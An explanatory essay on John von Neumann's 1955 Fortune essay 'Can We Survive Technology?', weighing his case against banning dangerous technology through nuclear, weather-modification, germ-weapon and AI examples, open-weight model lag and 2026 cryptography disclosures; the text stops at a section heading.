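# Von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?" and the case against banning dangerous technology

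## What von Neumann wrote in 1955, and why

In June 1955, Fortune magazine published "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay on the dangers of technological progress by the Hungarian-born American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957). He argued that the earth had become too small for the machines and weapons people were building. He thought banning the dangerous ones would not help, and that the only safety left was relative and depended on "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment". Writers on both sides of the debate over whether to pause or ban advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on the essay.

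### A weapons adviser in a cheerful series

By 1955 von Neumann was famous for work in several fields. As a young man he helped give quantum mechanics a firm mathematical foundation. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that founded game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. During the war he worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method that sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, a profile for Life magazine, Clay Blair (1957) estimated that this work brought the atomic bomb forward by at least a year. After the war von Neumann built computers and used them to work on the hydrogen bomb and the weather.

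Von Neumann was also a senior official. In October 1954 the White House announced his appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme (Physics Today, *Atomic Energy Commission*, 1954). A Senate group approved him unanimously the following March, with some discussion of his support for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose security clearance the commission had withdrawn the year before (The New York Times, *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C.*, 1955). He also continued to chair the Air Force's ballistic missile panel. In July 1955, a month after the essay came out, he helped to persuade President Eisenhower in person to put the intercontinental missile ahead of every other research programme. He was therefore not a detached observer when he told Fortune's readers that bans on dangerous technology would fail, since he was helping to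 build some of it, though this does not refute his arguments.

Fortune had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country twenty-five years later for a series titled "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson, Chief Justice Earl Warren and the union leader George Meany. David Sarnoff, chairman of the electronics company RCA, expected the material progress of the 1950s to look by 1980 like "a fumbling prelude" (quoted in Yarrow, *Fifty years ago, America's future was limitless. So what happened to optimism?*). When the essays came out as a book, the reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *The Fabulous Future* (1956) thought the contributors looked forward "in terms of the status quo". But the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, sets von Neumann apart from the rest of the series, pointing to section titles in his essay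 such as "Awful and more awful". Fortune's editors, in their headnote to the essay, called von Neumann's mood "constructive pessimism".

### How speed turned into size

Von Neumann argued that by 1955 the environment in which technology must develop had become "both undersized and underorganized". He reached this conclusion through a short argument about time.

Von Neumann wrote that the industrial revolution gave people more and cheaper energy, easier control over human actions, and faster communications. Each of these made the other two more effective, and together they sped up industry, trade, politics and migration. He held that most processes still took about as long as before, because human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors fix their duration. People instead did larger things in the same time, so the states, firms and markets that a given technology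 affected grew larger.

An example, with figures that are not von Neumann's, makes this step clearer. Suppose an organisation works on a daily cycle because its people do, and its orders travel 100 kilometres in a day. It can run a territory with a radius of roughly 100 kilometres. If its orders travel ten times faster, its people still work on a daily cycle, but the radius grows to 1,000 kilometres and the area becomes a hundred times larger. After a further twentyfold increase in speed, orders can reach the far side of the earth, 20,000 kilometres away, within a day, and the territory can grow no further.

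Until the early twentieth century, technology could spread over new territory while political units merged into bigger ones, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that progress created. Von Neumann called the room to expand "an essential safety factor". He does not describe in detail how it worked, but the idea seems to be that a technique which outgrew the state or market using it could move into a larger one. By 1955 this expansion was close to its limit, and the safety factor was lost. He dated the visible crisis to the 1940s, with some phases going back to 1914. He insisted that it resulted from the relation between technology, geography and political organisation, not from accidents or human errors, so more care in the laboratory would not end it.

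Much of the argument depends on von Neumann's claim, made in a single sentence, that human reaction times and habits set most time scales. The claim is plausible as a description of the past. It fails where a machine can sense, decide and act without waiting for a person, because greater speed then shortens the process itself. Von Neumann knew of such cases. In "Defense in Atomic War", a short piece from the same year, he wrote that a defender must counter the enemy's tricks almost at the instant they occur. In the Fortune essay, he also feared that minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. But he never revised the general claim. Dropping it would not restore the old safety factor, because the planet would stay the same size and people would also have less time to react.

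### Four technologies

His first evidence was military. He argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to fight independently, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Aircraft and modern communications alone might have been enough to end Russia's advantage, and nuclear weapons merely completed the trend. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He saw little chance that the two superpowers would settle into a purely passive balance. He thought such conditions would have led to war in any recent century, but he declined to predict one.

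The other three examples concern the period up to 1980. Nuclear reactors were close to competing with coal and oil on price, and von Neumann expected that "a few decades hence energy may be free". Industry would also learn to turn one chemical element into another on a large scale, which he compared to alchemy. Automation would spread from scientific calculation and accounting to factories and economic planning. He described computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that carried out millions of operations a second and made only a few errors a day or week. People would also learn to control the climate, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted. He estimated that the investment would be about what it took to build the railways.

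Von Neumann's predictions of free energy and industrial alchemy did not come true. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted much the same in 1954, so von Neumann was repeating the optimism of his own agency. Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"* later concluded that contributors to the whole series "almost categorically missed the mark". An annotator of von Neumann's essay on the website Fabius Maximus considers the passage on automation a good summary of the following decades. On climate control, the same annotator writes that more than sixty years later nobody is close to the detailed prediction von Neumann thought was near. Von Neumann was confident because he and the meteorologist Jule Charney had run the first weather forecasts on an electronic computer in 1950, and he seems to have expected control to follow soon after prediction.

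He did much better on warming. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil, he wrote, "may have changed the atmosphere's composition sufficiently" to warm the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He made this hedged remark in passing, and Ellenberg drops the "may" when he retells it. Robinson (2021), in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*, adds more to what von Neumann wrote, saying that he favoured introducing new technologies to engineer the climate. Von Neumann certainly thought they would come, and that they would tie nations' affairs together more tightly than the threat of war had done. But he also warned that "what could be done" is no guide to what should be done, and he foresaw "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". In 1956 he told Congress that weather and climate control might prove a bigger danger than intercontinental missiles.

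The failed forecasts weaken von Neumann's diagnosis somewhat. Apart from the bomb, deliberate climate control was his best example of a technology that acts on the whole earth at once. Instead, the climate warmed as a by-product of industry, and no state aimed that warming at another. This fits his claim that the planet is too small for its industry, but it gives less support to his expectation that states would exploit each new power as a weapon.

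His treatment of automation matters for anyone using the essay in debates about AI. He discusses computers as instruments of control, which people use to run factories and plan supplies. "Improvements in control", he wrote, are really improvements in passing information around an organisation or a machine. He does not consider a machine with aims of its own, or one that its owners cannot direct. But Blair reports that von Neumann spent his last working months studying brains and computers, and that he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not one day perform most functions of the human brain and build copies of itself. He left these ideas out of the Fortune essay, where the danger comes from what people, and above all states, do with the power they have.

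### Why the danger grows with usefulness

Von Neumann observed that all the technologies in his examples are useful, but all "can lend themselves to destruction". He also observed that most of them tend to produce effects that someone can project from any point on the earth to any other, which conflicts with a political order made of separate territories.

The first trait is what people now call dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve both good and harmful purposes. Von Neumann added that the more useful such techniques could be, "the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". He reasoned that technology provides only means of control, which can serve any purpose. For example, releasing a lot of energy makes a method valuable both for peaceful uses and for attacks. If usefulness and danger both depend on how much control people have gained, they will tend to rise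 together. He therefore concluded that the danger is intrinsic to technological power, rather than the result of the "particular perverse destructiveness of one particular invention".

He generalised from energy, automation, communications and climate, and did not test the claim against cases where it might fail, such as a technique with large benefits and little military value. The word "can" in the claim leaves room for exceptions. The claim leads into his next point, because if only a few inventions were dangerous, suppressing them would be the obvious remedy.

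### Bans, war and small decisions

Von Neumann called prohibition, meaning a lasting ban on inventing or developing a technology, a "pseudosolution". He thought it would fail because harmful techniques are too entangled with useful ones, because a state that broke the ban would gain an advantage over rivals that kept it, and, most importantly in his view, because it went against the whole ethos of the industrial age.

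Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be much better than banning technology. If the danger lies in what states do to one another with their new powers, ending war removes the main occasion for it without restricting those powers. Another contributor to the series, the playwright Robert Sherwood, argued that there was no longer any alternative to peace. Von Neumann was less sure. He observed that people's horror of war rises after each great war and then fades, and that the revulsion after 1914–18 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. The practical case against war was stronger than ever because the next one could be much more destructive, but people had believed that before and still gone to war. He granted that the danger seemed real this time, but added that a real danger may control human actions no better than "a convincing appearance of danger".

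According to Blair, von Neumann urged the United States after 1945 to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. He reasoned that the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently, and that the world government it needed could not come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. The 1955 Fortune essay starts from the same premise of a world grown too small, but it reaches a very different conclusion and nowhere recommends a first strike. Blair is also the source of the famous line, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He dates it to 1950 but doesn't say who heard it or on what occasion, and Life printed it in February 1957, after von Neumann's death. American Heritage, in a notice of William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrongly reports that Life quoted him in 1950. A reviewer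 of a recent biography in The New Republic suspects that he may have said it for effect. That is possible, but Blair presents von Neumann's support for preventive war as a settled position and the line as one expression of it.

Von Neumann had ruled out bans and was unsure that war would end, so he was left with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or perhaps year by year. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that it would be unreasonable to ask in advance for a complete recipe. His most hopeful answer was that humans had been through similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to survive them, "after varying amounts of trouble".

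Von Neumann still wanted new forms of governance. "Underorganized" is half of his diagnosis, and near the end he wrote that people will exploit powers such as climate control once they exist, so it will be necessary "to develop suitable new political forms and procedures". He did not say which. He argued that technological change transforms political relationships in ways nobody can predict and that most first guesses about it are wrong, so his readers should not take the reforms then on offer too seriously. It is therefore hard to cite him in support of any particular treaty, agency or licensing scheme, and harder still to cite him against having any, since he expected the political order of 1955 to prove inadequate and wanted people to build a replacement.

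## Can harmful technology be separated from useful technology?

Von Neumann gave two reasons why separating a field into harmful parts to suppress and useful parts to leave free would fail. Both appear in his essay under the heading "Science the indivisible".

1. The intertwining premise: the branches of technology, and the sciences beneath them, depend on one another so much that in the long run only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would stop one of them.
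2. The lions-and-lambs premise: harmful techniques are such near neighbours of useful ones that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs".

The two premises give different reasons a ban would fail. If the intertwining premise is right, a government may stop a branch for a while, but progress in neighbouring fields will bring it back. If the lions-and-lambs premise is right, nobody can separate harmful technology from useful technology to begin with. Von Neumann applied the words "in the long run" only to the intertwining premise, and he called the lions-and-lambs problem more "immediate".

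### Industries that stalled while others grew

Von Neumann did not explain how a ban on one branch of technology would spread to all the others, but a simple example shows how it could. Suppose a banned device would take a thousand engineers to build today, and better computers, materials and instruments from permitted fields halve that number every five years. After fifty years, one engineer could build it. A government that can detect a thousand-person project would struggle to detect one person, so to enforce the ban it would have to hold back the permitted fields too.

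Nuclear power is the best-known counterexample to von Neumann's argument. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but their share levelled off at about 20% in the late 1980s. After work began on the Shearon Harris reactor in North Carolina in 1978, American utilities didn't start another reactor that they would finish until 2013, at Vogtle in Georgia. It opened in 2023. The American economy more than tripled between 1978 and 2023. Other countries kept building reactors, but mostly to old designs. For example, a pebble-bed reactor that began producing power in China in 2021 is based on a German one that started up in 1967.

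No federal law prohibited nuclear reactors, but some states barred new ones. California did so in 1976, pending federal approval of a way to dispose of the waste, and Minnesota did so outright in 1994. Elsewhere, opponents and regulators made reactors so expensive that few utilities wanted one. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, treats this as a plausible example of a de facto ban, and concludes from it that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. Cheap fossil fuel and high interest rates also hurt the industry, so opposition was only part of the reason.

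Climate control, which von Neumann expected within a few decades, is a second case. Weather forecasting and deliberate climate intervention draw on the same atmospheric science. Forecasting has improved greatly since 1955, but intervention has hardly begun. In 2021, after Saami and environmental groups objected, the Swedish Space Corporation called off a balloon flight that a Harvard team had planned as a first step towards studying how particles in the stratosphere reflect sunlight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Von Neumann also underestimated how hard climate control would be, so this case is weaker evidence than the reactors.

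The phrase "in the long run" protects the premise from these cases, since someone can always reply that fifty years is not long enough. But without a date, the premise is of little use for policy. A government would be very glad to hold back a serious danger for fifty years, even if the danger arrived by the hundredth. Von Neumann himself was looking only twenty-five years ahead, and the American reactor industry stalled for longer than that.

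The premise looks stronger for technologies that quickly become cheap, such as AI. Nielsen points out that tiny teams can often build a system that outperforms one that took an enormous team and huge resources a few years earlier. But some of that decline in cost comes from AI research, so a ban that drove money and talent out of the field would slow the decline.

### Knowing how and having the means

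Von Neumann drew on his experience of military secrecy to support his claim that harmful technology cannot be separated from useful technology. Officials who try to keep "classified" science apart from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade", he wrote, and do not aim for longer. He expected a division into useful and harmful subjects to "diffuse into nothing in a decade".

The five-year figure is an insider's rule of thumb, and the ten-year figure is a guess by analogy with it. The analogy is loose because secrecy limits who knows something, while a ban limits what people may do even if they know how. And if officials never meant their secrets to last, the fact that they didn't last is poor evidence of what a determined effort could achieve.

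The design of the atomic bomb fits his estimate well. The United States tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design. In 1946, Fuchs and von Neumann filed a secret patent on a scheme for a hydrogen bomb.

But a weapon design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are still hard to make. Producing them requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are large, expensive and difficult to hide. Von Neumann noted that for most of reactor technology's first fifteen years, the main effort had gone into producing plutonium rather than power. More than eighty years after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons, though many more have physicists who understand them. Treaties and lack of interest explain part of this gap.

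A dangerous technology is easier to control when it depends mainly on equipment and materials rather than knowledge. Klaus Fuchs could carry a bomb design in his head, but an enrichment plant has to be built. Such equipment is often dual-use too, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Inspectors can still count plants and weigh uranium, which makes it possible to control who has how much without dividing nuclear physics into good and bad parts.

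In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be exceedingly hard to make a ban watertight, at least for technologies that do not need "rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Nielsen adds an example from computing of a technology that is hard to copy. The Dutch company ASML had a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and from 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guessed that catching up might take well over a decade. That is much longer than von Neumann's half a decade, even though the technology's general principles are not secret.

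### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted to put more work into vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

One present-day reader of the Fortune essay thinks von Neumann considered this strategy doomed, and disagrees with him. Von Neumann never discussed the strategy, and the term for it appeared 47 years after he wrote, but the reading is understandable. If nobody can tell useful technologies from harmful ones, nobody can speed up the first kind and hold back the second. He also wrote that any attempt to find "automatically safe channels" for progress must lead to frustration.

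The best reply to von Neumann is that changing the order of inventions does not require separating harmful and useful technology permanently. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in six years and a defence against it in ten, which leaves people unprotected for four years. If governments can delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, both will arrive at the same time, and the two fields may then merge again without much harm. Von Neumann insisted that a separation "would have to be enduring". He was right about a ban alone, because the danger returns when the ban lapses, but a separation can be temporary if a defence is ready by the time it ends. He estimated that a separation would last about ten years, which would leave a good deal of time to prepare a defence.

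This reply works only if a defence can be built. Nobody has yet found a reliable one against a large nuclear attack, so in that case there was no defence to develop first. The reply also requires someone to know which inventions are protective, which brings back von Neumann's premise in another form. Nielsen describes well-informed people who each find it obvious whether a technology is defensive, yet give opposite answers. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has immunised his own side. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate, arguing that it would help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put it on such a list, though he has come to think it plausible that using it for protection will prove essential.

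Nielsen still thinks the idea has clear applications, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety. For newer technologies, he recommends that independent evaluators regularly check whether a line of work is still protective. Von Neumann could have accepted that, since he objected to the notion of "automatically" safe channels, and regular checking is a form of day-to-day judgment.

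### How long a lead lasts in AI

AI depends on both knowledge and means. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but the finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers release "open-weight" models, meaning anyone can download the model's trained numbers and run it on their own machines. The time these models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a company can keep an ability to itself.

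At the beginning of December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the gap from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap at release has varied since 2024 without an obvious trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months on a different index. The gap is wider in computer security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months.

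These figures are all far below von Neumann's half a decade. They understate the lead somewhat, because they leave out models that companies have built but not released. They also measure something a little different from a leak, since the followers do much of the work themselves, with a lot of chips. But the practical result is similar for anyone who hopes to keep a dangerous ability behind a company's safeguards, because within months someone may publish a model with much the same ability, and nobody can recall it.

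Useful and harmful technology can also be hard to separate in computer security, because anyone who reads a published repair can see where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that an open-weight model turned published repairs to a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the same difficulty and proposes separating users instead of subjects. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can use identical words to ask how antibodies recognise a virus. An attacker can also split one alarming request into many harmless-looking ones. A system that uses only the wording of requests must therefore refuse some honest users, help some dishonest ones, or do both. Wybitul's system would sort the model's answers into risk categories,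 such as advanced virology, and check whether the user has the credentials for that category. Most answers would need no credentials. For the risky categories, a laboratory or university would confirm that the user works there. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

Wybitul suggests training a small module inside the model on the risky subject alone. The module would switch on whenever the model needed that knowledge, which would trigger the check. Nobody had shown that this works in large models when Wybitul proposed it. The system would still have to define the restricted subjects, but it could define them broadly, because researchers could still get access with a credential.

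This answers von Neumann's premise well for private misuse, but only while the developer keeps control of the model, so the gap of a few months still matters. It does little about the danger that worried von Neumann most, because a state that wants a weapon can give its own scientists the credentials they need.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 AI companies began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, and had to decide what to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.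 They withheld the methods and restricted access to the findings. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses.

In this case, nobody could suppress the harmful research and keep the useful research, because cryptographers learn to trust a system by trying and failing to break it. The companies instead controlled who learned the methods and when. A few people know them now, the government has had a warning, and everyone else has some time to change systems before the methods become known. This is differential technological development on a small scale, with the unusual advantage that the replacement already exists.

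Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

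The events mostly support her view. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. According to VandeHei, the government asked the companies to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. However, the companies made the discoveries with unreleased models that few others can match yet, so for now the tools for making such discoveries are less widely available than the mathematics.

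How much the secrecy helps will depend on how quickly people switch to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models reach the same ability six or seven months after the companies did, slower organisations will still be exposed. Changing the encryption also will not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

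## Can a ban be enforced, and would people accept one?

Even if governments could agree on what to ban, von Neumann thought they would fail to enforce it. His argument takes up four sentences of the Fortune essay, one for each step:

1. A ban must last, whereas even a few years of military secrecy can be useful.
2. Breaking a ban pays. Harmful techniques are close to useful ones and have military uses, which creates what von Neumann called "a competitive premium on infringement".
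3. Someone must therefore enforce the ban worldwide.
4. Only an authority of extraordinary "scope and perfection" could do so, and a world that had created one would already have resolved its international problems.

If he was right, a ban becomes possible only once states have stopped threatening each other, and by then they hardly need it.

### How good enforcement has to be

Von Neumann put no mathematics into this argument, but a simple model shows when enforcement must be nearly perfect. Suppose a state that breaks a ban gains G if nobody notices and loses L if others catch it, which happens with probability p. The state gains on average by breaking the ban when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, when p is less than G/(G + L). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, inspectors who catch more than one cheat in four remove the incentive. If the gain rises to 1,000 and the loss stays at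 30, they must catch more than about 97 in 100.

For most weapons, the advantage gained by breaking a ban is not that large, and a single breach would not be catastrophic. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, two years after the essay, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970. North Korea joined that treaty, left it and built a bomb. Even so, the system has probably limited the number of nuclear states without a world government.

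The gain from cheating on a ban can also be negative. A state that expects to lose control of what it builds has no reason to cheat, even if the inspectors are poor. The gain therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the technology, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Rainmaking as a weapon

Von Neumann expected states to use climate control as soon as they had it, writing that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". No one has achieved the large-scale control he forecast, but at least a modest form of rainmaking has been developed, and he already thought the evidence for it promising in 1955.

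From March 1967 to July 1972, the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, mainly Laos, to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Crews flew about 2,600 missions, releasing silver iodide or lead iodide into the clouds. American intelligence analysts estimated that rainfall rose by up to 30% in limited areas, but nobody could say with confidence how much rain would have fallen anyway. Journalists exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, and the Pentagon admitted it to a Senate committee in 1974.

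Von Neumann was right, then, that a state would use such a power, even a feeble one. The treaty that followed fits his essay less well. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Environmental Modification Convention together, and it opened for signature in May 1977. Its members promise not to use environmental modification against one another for hostile purposes if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". In an accompanying understanding, the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season.

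The convention forbids only hostile use and leaves research, development and peaceful use alone, so nobody has to separate good meteorology from bad. It is therefore not the kind of prohibition von Neumann argued against. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. There is no record of any member lodging a complaint.

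That silence probably means that there was little to restrain, though it could mean that the convention works. The Air Force had stopped seeding clouds almost five years before the convention opened for signature, and no army has since found a way to make weather a dependable weapon. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, lawyers argued over whether the convention covered such an act, but Iraq had never ratified it. Governments gave up something that barely worked, when they had almost nothing to gain by breaking the ban. The convention would face a real test if someone learned to steer storms or cool a region at will, but the rule would at least already be in place.

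### The germ weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is a harder case because it comes much closer to prohibition. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the exception for peaceful work reflects von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, since a laboratory that makes vaccines needs some of the same germs and equipment as one that makes weapons.

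The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, and it broke the ban almost from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

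This is about the best evidence for von Neumann's argument. The convention had no inspectors, so cheats were unlikely to be caught, and even a small expected gain made cheating worthwhile. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their weapons. Without verification, a state may cheat simply because it assumes that its rival does. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

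Even so, the Soviet Union gained little from cheating. It never used the weapons in a war with another member, and the United States, which had renounced its programme in 1969, did not restart it. Most members seem to have kept their promise. Von Neumann's argument explains why someone would break the ban, but it does not show that everyone else must then abandon it.

### Restraint before disaster

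Von Neumann's most important objection to prohibition was that it is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine people accepting it only if the disasters they feared had already happened and had destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. Even the world wars had not done that. Industrial life had recovered very quickly, perhaps most of all in the worst-hit places.

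People's eagerness to rebuild bombed factories is weak evidence of whether they would accept a ban on one particular weapon, because they rebuild to get wages and goods.

Von Neumann was also making a prediction when he wrote that the counsel of restraint "is unlikely to be heeded", and he never argued that heeding it would be wrong. He did think that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, so he would probably have disliked most bans. But someone who wants a ban can accept his forecast and regret it. Von Neumann was himself an official who thought restraint was hopeless. Such officials will not try it, so a forecast like his can help to bring itself about.

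Past moratoriums on technology have tended either to end within a few years or to become lasting law, and some did not follow a disaster.

| Measure | Harm beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1958 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; fallout from tests | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
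| Scientists' voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | None known | Work resumed under safety rules within about two years |
| National bans on human cloning, mostly from the late 1990s | None; nobody had cloned a human | Still in force in many countries |
| Germany's three-month shutdown of its older reactors, 2011 | The Fukushima accident in Japan | Germany went on to close all its reactors by 2023 |
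| US funding pause on experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Laboratory lapses, with no reported illness | The government lifted it in 2017 |

The cloning bans and the many national laws against editing genes that children would inherit contradict von Neumann's claim as he stated it. Legislators passed most of them before anyone had done what the laws forbade. The ban on germ weapons also came before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, although Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War.

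The claim holds up better in a narrower form, that states are less likely to give up a technology in advance when they have much to gain from it. Cloning people would make no country richer or stronger, and many voters found the idea repugnant, so countries gave up very little by banning it. The United States could do without germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons offered a large advantage, and states limited them only partially, after they had first been used. AI also offers large gains, so the cloning bans are weak evidence that states would give it up in advance.

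The public seems less attached to progress than von Neumann supposed. In an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Thinking AI is developing too fast is still far from wanting to ban it.

### Bostrom and Tabarrok on world government

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed differential technological development, starts from premises similar to von Neumann's but ends up taking the idea of a world authority seriously. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a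 ball back.

Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Up to this point, Bostrom is as pessimistic about bans as von Neumann.

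Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. General protection would require much stronger policing and global governance, including, for some inventions, real-time surveillance of the whole world. Bostrom treats this as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against other considerations, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

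Von Neumann feared states, so an authority that had pacified them would have little left to do. Bostrom also fears individuals, who would still be a threat under a world government at peace.

The weakest part of Bostrom's case is the idea of a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has seen no data series showing that it is getting easier for small groups to do great harm. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that black balls are extremely unlikely, and treats it and Bostrom's hypothesis as ends of a range. But he also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. A black ball might seem just as implausible until someone understood the science behind it, so the lack of an observed trend is only mildly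 reassuring.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, opposes global surveillance. He names von Neumann's essay as an inspiration but found its answer "pretty unsatisfying", and he proposes faster and broader progress instead. He argues that every dangerous technology probably has an antidote, such as vaccines for engineered viruses, and that having more people inventing improves the chance of finding it in time.

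In a simple example, with figures that are not Tabarrok's, an urn holds four balls: a danger, its antidote and two harmless ones. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the danger half the time. If they draw two at a time, it comes out before the danger or with it two-thirds of the time.

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as having it in use everywhere. This seriously weakens his argument, because if drawing the danger and its antidote together also ends in disaster, drawing two balls at a time is safe only one time in three, which is worse than drawing them singly. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger even if both arrive at once. That definition fixes the calculation, but it makes it much less obvious that every danger has an antidote.

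Tabarrok is more persuasive about the world state. To enforce a ban it would have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might create rivals, and keep nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. It might also lack the will to solve problems it was able to solve, just as almost every country keeps wasteful farm subsidies. Von Neumann asked for both scope and perfection, and Tabarrok gives good reasons to expect that a world state would have only the scope. Some commenters complained that he makes Bostrom sound like more of an advocate for a world state than Bostrom is. Tabarrok accepts that narrower kinds of global governance can bring big advantages.

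### A treaty enforced through chips

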